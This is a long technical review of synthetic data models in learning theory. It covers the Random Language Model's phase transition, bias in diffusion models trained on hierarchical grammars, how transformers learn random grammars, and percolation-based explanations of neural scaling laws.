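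To find out how the test loss can improve while the bias grows, the researchers used a tree-structured grammar with strings of 16 symbols, for which belief propagation gives the exact probabilities. They split the loss into two parts. The first measures how far the model's probabilities are from the exact ones. The second becomes smaller when the model gives the symbols in a particular example more probability than the noisy input justifies. Over new examples, the second part averages to zero because this overconfidence helps on some and hurts on others, so this part does not affect the test loss. On the training examples the average is not zero, so training can reduce both parts at once.

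A forward-backward experiment confirmed the bias. When its test loss was lowest, a model trained on 12,000 strings restored noisy training strings more accurately than noisy new ones. At an earlier stage of training, there was no detectable difference. The model also restored new strings better at the later stage, so it was generalising better even as it became more biased.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues attribute the bias to the network learning the hierarchy from the bottom up. A limited training set is enough to learn the lower levels reliably, and models trained on different sets learn them in the same way. The network then approximates the next level from its particular training examples. This approximation lowers the test loss but differs from one training set to another.

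To test this account, they used the filtering method described in "Random grammars with unequal rule weights" to compare the network with exact denoisers for versions of the grammar without its longest-range correlations. With 12,000 strings, the network came closest to the denoiser that lacked only the top level, and the bias began to grow after that. With 5,000 strings, the closest denoiser lacked two levels, and the biased phase was longer. With 70,000 strings, the bias was negligible.

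The face experiment is direct evidence of bias in models trained on real images, although the pictures and training sets were small. The explanation in terms of levels has been tested only on the grammar. It also cannot fully account for the bias, because the researchers found the same bias in a simple formula that spreads probability around the training strings, without a network or any training. They did not propose a remedy, but their results suggest that stopping at the lowest test loss may not be enough to protect private training data.

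*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* reports that diffusion models are more likely to memorise typical examples than unusual ones. The paper studies this partly with RHM data, typically training models on 20,000 of about 6.4 billion possible strings so that memorised strings are easy to identify.

### Chains of small changes

In *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps*, Kang, Levi and colleagues (2026) repeated the forward-backward experiment many times, starting each run from the previous result. With an exact denoiser, this chain is a Monte Carlo method that samples correctly in the long run if it can reach every valid example. With an added rule for accepting or rejecting changes, the chain could be used to search for variants of a picture or text that have a desired property.

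The smallest step for a string masks one token and refills it. In a grammar with few valid strings, this can leave the chain trapped on an island of similar strings, because every route off the island passes through an invalid string. Kang and colleagues calculated when this happens in the RHM. Changing one token can make changes elsewhere possible that were previously invalid. In a deep tree with a large vocabulary, each change opens up an average of

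f(s − 1)/((1 − sf²)(1 − f))

new ones. If this number is above 1, the possibilities multiply and the chain can travel through much of the grammar. If it is below 1, they die out. For s = 2, the threshold is at f ≈ 0.40. In simulations of four-level grammars, the time the chain took to settle peaked near the threshold calculated for trees of that size. Masking more tokens at each step allowed the chain to jump between islands.

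The step size also affects which level of the tree changes fastest. With single-token steps, a change passes from a symbol to its parent with probability f, but the parent's level has s times fewer symbols. The fraction of symbols that change is therefore multiplied by sf at each level up the tree. The higher levels change more slowly than the tokens if sf is less than 1 and faster if it is greater than 1. Masking enough tokens at each step also makes the higher levels change faster.

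Kang and colleagues looked for this reversal in 256 passages of web text, using the layers of the language model Mistral 7B to represent the levels of the tree. When the chain changed one token at a time, the text changed slowly, and many deeper layers changed more slowly than the early ones. The order reversed at about 80% masking, and a second diffusion language model gave a similar result. On 20 photographs, the deep layers of an image classifier changed more slowly than the early ones at 10% noise and slightly faster at 80%.

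Kang and colleagues conclude that single-token changes leave natural text confined to islands, as in a grammar with a small f, but their experiments do not show this directly. After about 300 masked tokens in total, the diffusion model's accumulated errors began to turn the text into nonsense, so no chain ran long enough to distinguish being trapped from moving slowly. They used the 80% figure to estimate where text belongs on the RHM's map of possible behaviours, so it does not confirm a prediction either. Predicting it would have required a separate measurement of f for natural language.

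## Random grammars with unequal rule weights

In the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), each symbol has m equally likely rules and every other rule is forbidden ("Classification with the Random Hierarchy Model"). The Random Language Model (RLM) instead allows every rule, so each of its N hidden symbols can produce any of the N² ordered pairs of hidden symbols, but some rules have far larger weights than others.

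The physicist Eric De Giuli introduced the model in *Random Language Model* (2018). A branching rule, a → bc, replaces a hidden symbol with two others, and a word rule, a → B, replaces it with a word. The logarithm of each branching rule's weight comes from a bell curve with variance 1/(2ε), where ε acts as a temperature. A rule one standard deviation above the average has 2.7 times the typical weight at ε = 0.5 and about 22,000 times at ε = 0.005. Lowering the temperature therefore takes a grammar from using all its rules about equally to relying on a few. The word rules have a separate temperature. De Giuli chose this distribution because languages change slowly, and many small independent changes to the logarithm of a weight add up to a bell curve.

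The model generates each sentence from a start symbol. Each hidden symbol becomes a word with a probability slightly above one half and otherwise splits into two hidden symbols. Unlike in the RHM, sentences therefore vary in length, and a symbol can reappear among its own descendants, as when an English clause contains another clause.

### A disputed transition

De Giuli generated about 7,200 such grammars and sampled 200 sentences from each. At high temperature, the entropy of the hidden symbols was close to its maximum, ln N. The sentences obeyed their grammar but were almost indistinguishable from random strings. Below a certain temperature the entropy dropped, and some hidden symbols became much more common than others.

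De Giuli explained the drop as a competition between energy and entropy. A sentence of ℓ words has about 2ℓ hidden symbols, so the logarithm of the number of ways to choose them is about 2ℓ ln N. Favouring heavily weighted rules raises the log-weight by about ℓ/√(2ε). These two terms balance when ε is of order 1/ln²N. Some of the simulations fitted 1/ln N better, and De Giuli's follow-up, *Emergence of order in random languages* (2019), also predicted 1/ln N.

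De Giuli also suggested that a child learning a first language starts with nearly equal weights and makes them more unequal until the grammar passes through the transition and begins to carry information. Nakaishi and Hukushima (2021) argued in *Absence of Phase Transition in Random Language Model* that no such transition exists.

Their argument follows a single branch down a very large tree. Each symbol on the branch depends only on its parent, so the branch is a Markov chain, and its long-run symbol frequencies determine the order parameter that De Giuli used. As long as N is finite and the temperature is above zero, every rule has a positive probability. The long-run frequencies then depend smoothly on the weights, and the distribution of the weights depends smoothly on the temperature, so the order parameter also changes smoothly with temperature.

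A finite magnet has no sharp transition either, so the behaviour as N grows matters most. Nakaishi and Hukushima measured how far the distribution of symbol frequencies departs from a bell curve in grammars with 2 to 10 hidden symbols. The temperature at which the departure was greatest moved towards zero as N increased. They concluded that the change is gradual even for infinitely many symbols, and that a child's language probably differs from an adult's only in degree.

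### Each choice of rule is a random energy model

*Phase structure of the Random Language Model* (Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt, 2026) lowers the temperature as N grows, keeping x = ε ln N fixed. This scaling made it possible to use the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced in 1980 as the simplest spin glass. The model has no couplings, and each configuration has an independent random energy and a probability given by the Boltzmann distribution. At high temperature, an enormous number of configurations share the probability. Below a freezing temperature, a few of the lowest-energy configurations have nearly all of it.

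The same mathematics applies to the choice of rule for a hidden symbol. Its N² rules are the configurations, and a rule whose log-weight is X above average has energy −X. About N²e^(−εX²) of the rules have log-weights about X above average, each with a weight proportional to eˣ. Their combined weight is therefore proportional to e^(X−εX²), which is largest at X = 1/(2ε). But N²e^(−εX²) falls below one at X = √(2 ln N/ε), and a grammar is unlikely to contain any rule beyond that point. When ε ln N is below 1/8, 1/(2ε) lies beyond that point, and the few heaviest rules have most of the total weight.

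Above x = 1/8, about N^(2−1/(4x)) rules matter for each symbol. For N = 1,000, that is roughly 32,000 of the million possible rules at x = 1/2 and 1,000 at x = 1/4. At x = 1/8, this number no longer grows with N.

The calculation also shows why De Giuli's first estimate had the wrong power of the logarithm. The estimate used the log-weight of a typical heavy rule, about 1/√(2ε), but the heaviest of the N² rules has a log-weight √(2 ln N/ε) above average.

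Giorlandino and colleagues found two earlier transitions by checking when belief propagation stops giving uniform probabilities. Each probability involves a sum of random rule weights. For a sum of Nᵏ weights, the fluctuations follow a bell curve only above x = 1/k. Below that, rules with exceptionally large weights dominate the fluctuations, although the sum stays close to its average down to x = 1/(4k).

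| Value of x | Temperature ε for N = 40 | Sum that stops behaving normally | What appears below this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | over the N possible parents of a pair | correlations between siblings |
| 1/2 | 0.14 | over the N² combinations of parent and sibling | unequal frequencies of single symbols |
| 1/8 | 0.034 | over the N² rules of one parent | a few rules dominate |

The upper two changes are subtle. In a very large grammar, most pairs stay close to their average frequency down to x = 1/4, and most single symbols do so down to x = 1/8. The change at x = 1/8 is much larger. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026), a longer account of the theory, gives the entropy per hidden symbol as about (1 − 1/(8x)) ln N between x = 1/2 and x = 1/8. At x = 1/4, this is half the maximum possible entropy. Below x = 1/8, the entropy stays finite no matter how many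 symbols the grammar has.

Giorlandino and colleagues write that their results settle the debate, and the results do explain how both sides could be right. The freezing temperature is 1/(8 ln N), which goes to zero as N grows, so a grammar at any fixed temperature produces babble once it has enough symbols. Nakaishi and Hukushima looked for a transition at a fixed temperature, where there is none. This doesn't establish whether the other limit is the natural one for language. Giorlandino and colleagues argue that it is, because adding features such as case, tense and gender to the hidden symbols multiplies their number.

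The derivation for a single choice of rule is solid. For whole texts, where the same rules recur, the theory relies on an approximation that averages over the rule weights but leaves out values too large to be likely in a finite grammar. In simulations with up to 40 symbols, the average energy per rule followed one predicted formula above x = 1/8 and another below it. The sharp transition would be hard to see in any simulation, because going from 40 symbols to 1,600 only doubles ln N.

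Nakaishi and Hukushima had suggested looking for a transition in grammars whose rules depend on neighbouring symbols. Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (*Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions*, 2026) simulated such a grammar with 20 symbols. As they increased the sentence length from 16 to 4,096 symbols, they found signs of a transition at a fixed temperature. Toji and colleagues think that symbols far apart in a finished sentence can be connected because they were neighbours when the sentence was short.

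### Vocabulary growth and long contexts

The number of different words in a text grows roughly as the square root of its length, a regularity called Heaps' law. In a frozen grammar, new rules also appear more slowly as the text gets longer. Giorlandino and colleagues calculated that the number of different rules at x = 1/8 grows as the text length to the power 0.54, and suggested that natural languages lie near the freezing transition.

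De Giuli's longer account weakens this suggestion. In that account, the exponent for a large grammar is about √(8x), which is close to 1 at the transition and falls to one half only at x = 1/32. Corrections for finite grammars lower the exponent, and in simulations with 40 symbols it was about one half near the transition. An exponent of one half therefore does not determine where a language lies on the phase diagram.

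The number of different words also depends on the word rules. De Giuli estimated the corresponding large-grammar exponent for seven languages from published vocabulary counts, on a scale where 1 marks the freezing of the word rules. The estimates were 0.67 to 0.82 for six languages and 0.50 for Hebrew. De Giuli then predicted how the number of words falls with their frequency, and the result agreed with measurements within their uncertainty for every language except French, where it was slightly too low. This agreement is limited evidence for the grammar, because most of the estimates of N used in the predictions also came from word frequencies. The calculation also treats the choice of words separately from the tree above them, so it hardly tests the hierarchy.

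Another comparison uses the entropy of text. Claude Shannon estimated it by having people guess the next character, and thought that uncertainty about that character levelled off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the cross-entropy of language models often keeps falling as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters.

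Giorlandino and colleagues matched this decline for OLMo 2, an open language model, with a curve that has two fitted constants and falls as −½ ln ln K, where K is the context length. De Giuli's longer account uses a different formula. Sentences in the RLM are independent, so an earlier one cannot help to predict a later one. De Giuli therefore adds the assumption that each document has its own version of the grammar, and that each new rule in the text reveals one bit about that version. The benefit of further context is then proportional to the rate at which new rules appear, which falls roughly as K^(√(8x)−1).

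With three fitted constants, this formula matched most of the curves for four language models and three text collections very well. The fitted values of x were between 0.001 and 0.016, far below the freezing point at 0.125. On the same web text, √(8x) ranged from 0.21 to 0.36 depending on which language model was used to measure the entropy, so the fit partly describes the models rather than English. Two different formulas also fit the OLMo 2 data, which suggests that matching a slow, smooth decline is weak evidence for any one formula.

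### Dense grammars in stages, sparse grammars at once

*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, 2026) studies how inequality among the rule weights affects learning. It uses an RLM with a fixed two-level tree. A root produces two hidden symbols, each hidden symbol produces two tokens, and a transformer predicts the fourth token from the first three. Hidden symbols and tokens share a vocabulary of size V, which replaces N. A sparsity parameter b replaces the temperature, with x = 1/(2b²), so the freezing transition is at b = 2.

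They trained two-layer transformers with Adam, using new examples at every step, so training time is proportional to the number of examples. At b = 1.2 the grammar is dense, meaning each symbol uses many rules. The transformers first learned to predict the fourth token from its sibling, the third. The loss then plateaued until the transformers learned to use the first two tokens as well. At V = 48, this plateau lasted for roughly a thousandfold increase in training time. Across vocabularies of 12 to 64 symbols, the time to the middle of the first drop in loss grew as V^1.00, and the time to the middle of the second grew as V^(3.04 ± 0.34). Doubling the vocabulary therefore doubles the first time and multiplies the second by about eight.

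At b = 6, where each symbol uses only a few rules, there was no plateau. The transformers learned to use all three tokens together, in a time that grew as V^0.44, close to a square root. The first two tokens carried more information relative to the sibling than they did in the dense grammar, so a lack of information in them does not explain the missing plateau. At the transition, b = 2, learning still had two stages, with exponents of 0.73 and 2.06.

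In the equal-weight grammar, a transformer's successive stages are a factor of m² apart. This suggests why the stages merge when the weights are unequal, since they should stay close together if the effective number of rules stays small as the vocabulary grows. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta leave open whether the correlation argument behind the m² factor also explains the V³ law.

They do have an argument for the exponents of 1 and 1/2, which also appeared when transformers predicted the second token from the first in a grammar with one level. The argument uses a simpler learner, a table with an adjustable score for each pair of tokens. Adam divides the average gradient of each score by the gradient's typical size, so when noise dominates, the score moves at a speed proportional to its gradient's signal-to-noise ratio. The training time is then proportional to the distance the score has to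 move, divided by this ratio.

In an extremely sparse grammar, each of the V parents has one rule, so each pair that occurs appears in about 1/V of the examples. Those examples push its score by about 1, and the others hardly move it. The average push is 1/V and the standard deviation is 1/√V, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 1/√V. The score has to move by about ln V to raise the probability of the correct token from 1/V to near 1. The time this takes therefore grows as √V ln V.

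In a dense grammar, each of the V² pairs has a probability of about 1/V², so the noise in its gradient is about 1/V. The signal is C, the typical difference between a pair's probability and the value it would have if the two tokens were independent. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore VC. The score has to change by the relative difference, C/(1/V²) = V²C. Dividing this by the signal-to-noise ratio gives V, regardless of the strength of the correlation.

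The exponents depend on the training algorithm as well as the grammar. Plain gradient descent, which doesn't divide by the typical size of the gradient, would take times of order V and V². The argument also requires small batches. With two examples per step, the table followed both predictions, but the two-level transformers used 128 examples per step, more than the size of any vocabulary tested. With batches this large, the argument predicts no power-law growth in the sparse case, so the transformers' square-root law remains unexplained. The dense exponent also depends on the choice of milestone, rising to 1.45 if the first stage counts as finished when 90% of the drop is complete.

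Depth matters in only one of the regimes. At b = 2, transformers with one attention layer stalled above the lowest possible loss and those with two layers reached it, whereas one layer was enough at b = 6.

### Cutting the hierarchy at a chosen level

These experiments measure when a transformer learns a grammar, but not what it computes afterwards. *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) compares trained transformers with belief propagation, the exact method for data with a known tree. Its grammar has random, unequal weights like the RLM, but each pair of symbols has only one possible parent, as in the RHM. The main experiments use four symbols and a fixed tree with four levels below the root, so each string is 16 symbols long.

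They developed hierarchical filtering, which removes the correlations above a chosen level of the tree. The filtered model draws each symbol at level k independently, given only the root, with the same probability that it would have in the full tree. Below level k, it applies the grammar as usual. With k = 2, for example, the string consists of four blocks of four symbols. Symbols within a block are correlated as before, but different blocks are connected only through the root. With k = 4, even neighbouring symbols are independent once the root is known. Each filtered model has its own version of belief propagation.

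The researchers trained transformers with four attention layers to identify the root symbol or fill in one masked symbol. With enough data, the transformers reached the best possible accuracy. Any sufficiently good predictor would do the same, so this result alone is little evidence of how the transformers make their predictions. As a stronger test, the researchers applied transformers trained at one filtering level to strings from another, where belief propagation with the original rules is no longer optimal. The transformers' accuracy fell to exactly the level of this mismatched algorithm.

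The networks' output probabilities for masked symbols were also close to the exact probabilities, even though the networks were given only the correct symbols during training, never their probabilities. The match was looser but still strong on strings of completely random symbols, which are very unlike the training data.

The filtered algorithms also helped track what a transformer learned during training. When trained on the full grammar, it first came closest to the algorithm for k = 4, then to those for k = 3, 2 and 1, and finally to the exact one, so it learned short-range correlations before long-range ones. While it was learning the higher levels, its accuracy on heavily filtered strings fell because it had begun to rely on correlations that those strings lack. Garnier-Brun and colleagues later used the same algorithms to study biased generalisation in diffusion models.

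The attention weights indicate how the computation is spread over the layers. In a transformer trained on the full grammar, attention in successive layers combined symbols over increasingly large blocks, as belief propagation does when it moves up the tree. In a transformer trained at k = 4, where there are no blocks to combine, attention was almost uniform.

They then trained small networks, called probes, to identify a symbol's ancestors from each layer's representation of it. The probes identified ancestors accurately up to the level of the tree corresponding to the layer, and less accurately beyond it. A probe can sometimes work out an answer that the layer does not contain, but this would not explain why higher ancestors became readable only in later layers, because all the probes had the same training data.

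Belief propagation takes eight steps here because it passes messages up the tree and then down again, but the transformer has only four layers. Garnier-Brun and colleagues constructed by hand a four-layer transformer that fills in masked symbols exactly. It computes the upward and downward messages at the same time, which requires storing more information for each symbol. This proves that four layers are enough, but not that trained transformers compute the messages this way.

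The comparison is also easier than for language, because the tree is fixed and a complete string has only one derivation. Garnier-Brun and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ghazal Khalighinejad and colleagues in which transformers had to find the most probable tree for each sentence. When the grammar was highly ambiguous, the transformers could fall short of the exact algorithm.

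## Percolation clusters as a model of data

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart built a power law into their grammar by making some rules rarer than others. Percolation, a standard model in statistical physics, produces power laws without having them built in. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) proposes percolation as an explanation of why networks trained on very different kinds of data all follow scaling laws.

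### Why high-dimensional lattices behave like trees

In percolation, each site of a lattice is independently occupied with probability p and otherwise empty. Occupied neighbours belong to the same cluster. When p is small, all clusters are small. Above a threshold, one cluster extends across the lattice, however large the lattice is, and physicists call it the infinite cluster.

A lattice of this kind can serve as a small picture, like a configuration of a magnet. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) trains a transformer on 16-by-16 lattices to generate clusters that reach from bottom to top. *Neural Renormalization Group Flow for Percolation* (2026) describes a network that learned from small lattices and could then reconstruct the clusters of larger ones. In Brill's model, by contrast, the lattice is the space of all possible inputs, and each site is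 one input. This space has many dimensions, which makes percolation easier to solve.

In a high-dimensional lattice, a path that leaves a site almost never returns to it, so clusters have hardly any loops. Physicists therefore replace the lattice with an infinite tree, the Bethe lattice, in which every site has z neighbours. Each site reached from another has z − 1 new neighbours, of which (z − 1)p are occupied on average. A cluster can be infinite only if this number is above 1, so the threshold is p_c = 1/(z − 1). A site in a d-dimensional lattice has 2d neighbours, so for d = 100 the threshold is 1/199, or about 0.5%. Below the threshold, the average size of an occupied site's cluster grows as 1/(p_c − p), from about 10 sites when p is 90% of the threshold to about 100 when it is 99%.

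At the threshold, the number of clusters with s sites is proportional to s^(−5/2). *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2025) reviews the derivation. Suppose the number is proportional to s^(−τ). Slightly below the threshold, this law holds up to a cut-off size, which grows as 1/(p_c − p)² according to an exact calculation on the tree. The average size of an occupied site's cluster is proportional to the sum of s² × s^(−τ) up to the cut-off. This sum grows as the cut-off to the power 3 − τ, and so as 1/(p_c − p) to the power 2(3 − τ). The direct calculation of the average gave a power of 1, so τ must be 5/2.

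In a cluster of s sites, the path between two typical sites has about √s steps. In a high-dimensional lattice, this path resembles a random walk, which covers a distance proportional to the square root of its number of steps. The cluster's width therefore grows as s^(1/4), so a cluster twice as wide has 16 times as many sites. A solid four-dimensional object would grow in the same way, so physicists say that the cluster has a fractal dimension of 4. The path length and the width grow with s at these rates in every lattice of six or more dimensions.

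### Clusters as subtasks

A language model may have to write a sonnet, a Python program or a chess move, depending on the prompt. Brill represents this by letting the rule that connects inputs to labels vary between inputs. Two neighbouring inputs are linked if the same rule gives the right label for both. Inputs joined by a chain of links form a cluster, and each cluster is a subtask that a network can learn from examples. The network can only memorise an input that has no links.

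Brill's second assumption is that the links can be treated as random, because pixels and tokens are arbitrary formats unrelated to the structure of the world they describe. The assumption fails when the format carries the relevant structure, as in a table of hand-picked measurements or in modular arithmetic.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea that networks learn separate subtasks. It conjectured that a network's knowledge consists of indivisible pieces, called quanta, which the network either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first. A quantum might be a fact or the skill of continuing a number sequence. If the quantum of rank k is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), a network that has learned the first n quanta has an avoidable loss proportional to n^(−α). When each quantum takes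 up the same number of parameters, this loss falls as N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters. When each quantum must occur a fixed number of times in the training set to be learned, the loss falls as P^(−α/(1+α)), where P is the number of training examples. Hutter had derived the same law for a learner that memorises single features.

Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with this structure from 500 parity problems. One part of the input selects the problem, and the label is the parity of the three bits, out of 100, assigned to that problem. The frequencies of the problems followed a power law with α = 0.4. Networks with one hidden layer learned each problem rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell smoothly as a power law. A smooth scaling law can therefore result from many sudden improvements, as it does in the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM).

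The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might explain this more simply than many small quanta. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) links the same theory to board games, where the frequencies of positions in games played by the program AlphaZero follow a power law.

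The quanta hypothesis assumes a power law and leaves α free. Brill's model is meant to derive the power law and fix α.

### Ranking the clusters

At the threshold, a randomly chosen occupied site lies in a cluster of s sites with probability proportional to s × s^(−5/2) = s^(−3/2), since a large cluster has more sites to choose from. The probability that its cluster has at least s sites is then proportional to s^(−1/2). Brill ranks the clusters from the largest down and takes the rank k to be proportional to this probability. Cluster size then falls as k^(−2).

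Learning a cluster lowers the loss in proportion to its size, because that many inputs depend on it. Setting k^(−2) equal to k^(−(α+1)) gives α = 1. For a general size exponent τ, the result is

α = (3 − τ)/(τ − 2),

which for τ = 5/2 is (1/2)/(1/2) = 1.

The ranking step is doubtful. A cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large, so it must be found by counting clusters instead of sites. Summing s^(−5/2) over all sizes from s upwards gives a rank proportional to s^(−3/2), so the size of the k-th largest cluster should fall as k^(−2/3), more slowly than k^(−2). At the percolation threshold, the largest cluster's share of occupied sites shrinks towards zero as the lattice grows, whereas k^(−2) would give it about 61%. With k^(−2/3), most sites lie in small clusters, and a network that had learned all the largest ones would still have most of its loss left.

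Brill's ranking is correct for a different collection, built by repeatedly picking a random site, finding its cluster and adding that cluster to the list once. This procedure favours large clusters. The predictions that follow from the ranking hold for such a collection, but not for the full set of clusters on a lattice.

### How fast the error falls

A network also has to approximate the rule within each cluster. If it can divide a cluster into n pieces, the width of each piece shrinks as n^(−1/4), because the cluster is four-dimensional. A method that predicts a constant on each piece makes errors proportional to the width, so its squared error falls as n^(−1/2). A ReLU network can fit a linear function on each piece, so its errors are proportional to the square of the width and its squared error falls as n^(−1).

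Let N be the number of degrees of freedom of a model, the independent quantities it can adjust. The best strategy is to assign them to the largest cluster until assigning more to the second largest would help more, then to divide them between both, and so on. For a ReLU network, the kth largest cluster receives a share proportional to 1/k. Many subtasks therefore improve in parallel, whereas Michaud and colleagues had assumed that each is learned completely or not at all. The predicted loss falls roughly as N^(−1), apart from logarithmic factors.

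In a training set of P examples, about P/k² come from the cluster of rank k, so only clusters up to rank √P are likely to appear. Clusters beyond that rank contribute a loss proportional to 1/√P, which gives a data exponent of 1/2.

Above the percolation threshold, the infinite cluster contains most of the data, and there is only one rule to approximate. Brill identifies this regime with an older theory by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, in which the data lie on a single surface and the scaling exponent is inversely proportional to the surface's dimension. That dimension is 4 at the threshold and rises towards d far above it, where the curse of dimensionality returns. Far below the threshold, a network can do little except memorise the data. Brill suggests that real datasets lie near the threshold because people choose tasks that are both useful and learnable, but the percolation model itself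 has no mechanism that brings p to that value.

Brill tested the theory with nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts a label from the closest training example, rather than with a neural network. Each dataset had 316 clusters of 300 to 30 million sites, grown on a tree that approximates a 100-dimensional lattice. Each site's label was its parent's label plus a random step. Brill supplied a complete map of every cluster and specified which cluster each point belonged to, so the method did not have to discover the subtasks. Brill also fitted the number of examples equivalent to one degree of freedom for each cluster. With these fitted values, the results for 50 random sets of clusters matched the predicted curves well.

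This is a weak test of the ranking. Brill grew each cluster from a single starting site, which produces exactly the collection of clusters for which the ranking holds. Nearest-neighbour regression also has an exponent of 1/2 on a single cluster, so the many-cluster datasets could not produce a clearly different exponent.

*Investigating Neural Scaling Laws Emerging from Deep Data Structure*, a project that Brill supervised, extended this work to neural networks, using a single cluster placed in ordinary space. Nearest-neighbour regression gave an exponent of 0.49, close to the predicted 0.5. The predicted exponent for neural networks was 1, but two attempts gave about 0.7 and 0.5. Other label functions gave the expected exponent, though only over short ranges. The write-up suggests that the label functions may have been too simple and that training may not have been optimal. Only the second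 explanation fits the theory, which predicts that error falls faster for simpler functions.

### The comparison with language models

Brill compares the predicted data exponent of 0.5 with measurements on Chinchilla, a family of language models that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained at DeepMind in 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.28, and a later reanalysis by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues gave 0.37 ± 0.02. Halving the avoidable loss takes 4 times the data at an exponent of 0.5, about 6.5 times at 0.37 and about 12 times at 0.28.

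Brill treats the predicted exponent of 0.5 as the best any model could achieve and concludes that language models could still learn somewhat more efficiently from data. This reading makes the prediction hard to refute, because any lower exponent can be attributed to inefficient learning. The two estimates for the same models also differ by 0.09, not much less than the 0.13 between the higher estimate and the prediction.

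The predicted exponent for model size depends on how degrees of freedom relate to parameters. If every parameter is one degree of freedom, the exponent should be 1, almost three times the measured 0.34 or 0.35. But a network with one narrow layer can't make full use of the parameters in its other layers, so there may be fewer degrees of freedom than parameters. If they are instead proportional to the network's width, the predicted exponent for the Chinchilla family is 0.387, because width in those models grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.387. This is close to the measurements, but Brill offers this way of converting parameters to degrees of freedom only as a conjecture. Until someone can measure a network's degrees of freedom independently, the comparison can't establish whether the theory is right.

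The quanta that Michaud and colleagues looked for in language allow a more direct comparison. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token they computed the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and they grouped tokens with similar gradients. One group consisted of numbers that continue a sequence. Group size fell with rank k roughly as k^(−1.24). They had expected k^(−1.08) from how fast the loss fell with model size, and they put the uncertainty of the measured exponent at 0.2 or more. The measurement is too imprecise to confirm their theory, since it allows α to be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.44. The measured exponent is still far from the −2 of Brill's ranking, and also fairly far from the −2/3 that counting clusters gives. Other theories derive the exponents from measured properties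 of text ("Predicting the scaling exponents of language models").

### A tree of latent variables

The 2024 model has subtasks but no structure within them. Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, added a hierarchy. They start with the sites of a cluster unconnected, each with its own latent variable, and add the links between neighbours one at a time in random order. Each link merges two groups of sites and creates a latent variable that applies to every site in the merged group.

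If four sites a, b, c and d lie in a row, and links join a to b, then c to d, then b to c, there is a latent variable for each site and for each of the merged clusters ab, cd and abcd. Each latent variable has a random value drawn from a bell curve. The label of a is the sum of the values for a, ab and abcd, divided by √3 to keep labels comparable between sites with few and many latent variables. In a cluster of 200,000 sites, about 560 mergers affect a typical site.

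The hierarchy in percolation clusters, like the one in a spin glass, sorts whole examples into nested groups, such as "poodle" within "dog". The hierarchy in the RHM instead relates parts to wholes ("Classification with the Random Hierarchy Model").

No computer can store a 100-dimensional lattice, so Brill and Carlson needed a way to generate clusters without one. At the threshold, percolation clusters of a given size have the same distribution as trees drawn at random from all trees with that many labelled nodes. In 1999 Jim Pitman showed that adding the links of such a tree in random order is equivalent to repeatedly merging two groups of nodes, where the probability of choosing a pair is proportional to its combined size.

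The new algorithm, the cyclic coalescent, carries out this process with very little computation:

1. Arrange the n nodes in a random circle, each as its own group.
2. Pick a node at random. Link it to a random node in the next group around the circle.
3. Merge the two groups and create their latent variable. Repeat until one group remains.

A randomly chosen node is more likely to lie in a large group. If k groups remain, the node lies in group i with probability nᵢ/n, where nᵢ is the group's size, and group j comes directly after group i with probability 1/(k − 1). Multiplying these and adding the case in which i follows j gives (nᵢ + nⱼ)/(n(k − 1)), which is the probability that i and j merge in Pitman's process. The running time grows almost linearly with n.

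For datasets with many clusters, each new point starts a cluster with probability 1/3 and otherwise joins an existing one chosen with probability proportional to its size. The number of clusters of size s then falls as s^(−5/2), as percolation theory requires. The size of the kth largest cluster therefore falls as k^(−2/3), which differs from the 2024 test. The algorithm places each cluster in a 100-dimensional space by taking a random step along every link.

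### What the trained networks contain

Brill and Carlson trained residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, to predict the labels. One dataset was a single cluster of 200,000 points. The other began with two million points in many clusters, from which they removed the clusters with fewer than 500 points. They measured performance by R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for:

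| Method | One cluster | Many clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Residual network | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Ridge regression, a linear method, scores low, so the task is not linear. Nearest-neighbour regression does about as well as the network without using the hierarchy, so a high R² is not evidence that the network has learned the hierarchy.

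Brill and Carlson looked for the latent variables by training linear probes, which estimate a latent variable's value as a weighted sum of a layer's activations. The probes were more accurate on the activations than on the raw inputs. The advantage was smaller for the latent variables that matter most for the overall error, which tend to cover many points. Brill and Carlson suggest that these large groups of points are already easy to tell apart by their position in the input space. Part of the advantage may come from the probes having more numbers to combine, since a block has 1,024 or 2,048 hidden units and an input has only 100 numbers. Probing an untrained network of the same size would help separate this effect from the effect of learning.

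The latent variables did not appear in any order across the layers. All three blocks represented coarse and fine groups about equally well, and probes for the running sum of values down the hierarchy showed no progression either. But in the transformers that Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained on a part-whole grammar, higher ancestors became readable in later layers. The two experiments differ in both architecture and kind of hierarchy, so it is unclear which difference is responsible.

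The dataset is meant as a test bed for interpretability tools, such as sparse autoencoders, which try to identify what a network's activations represent. When researchers make a sparse autoencoder larger, a feature for a broad concept often splits into several narrower ones. With percolation data, researchers could check whether such a split is a mistake by comparing each feature with the data's known groups and subgroups.

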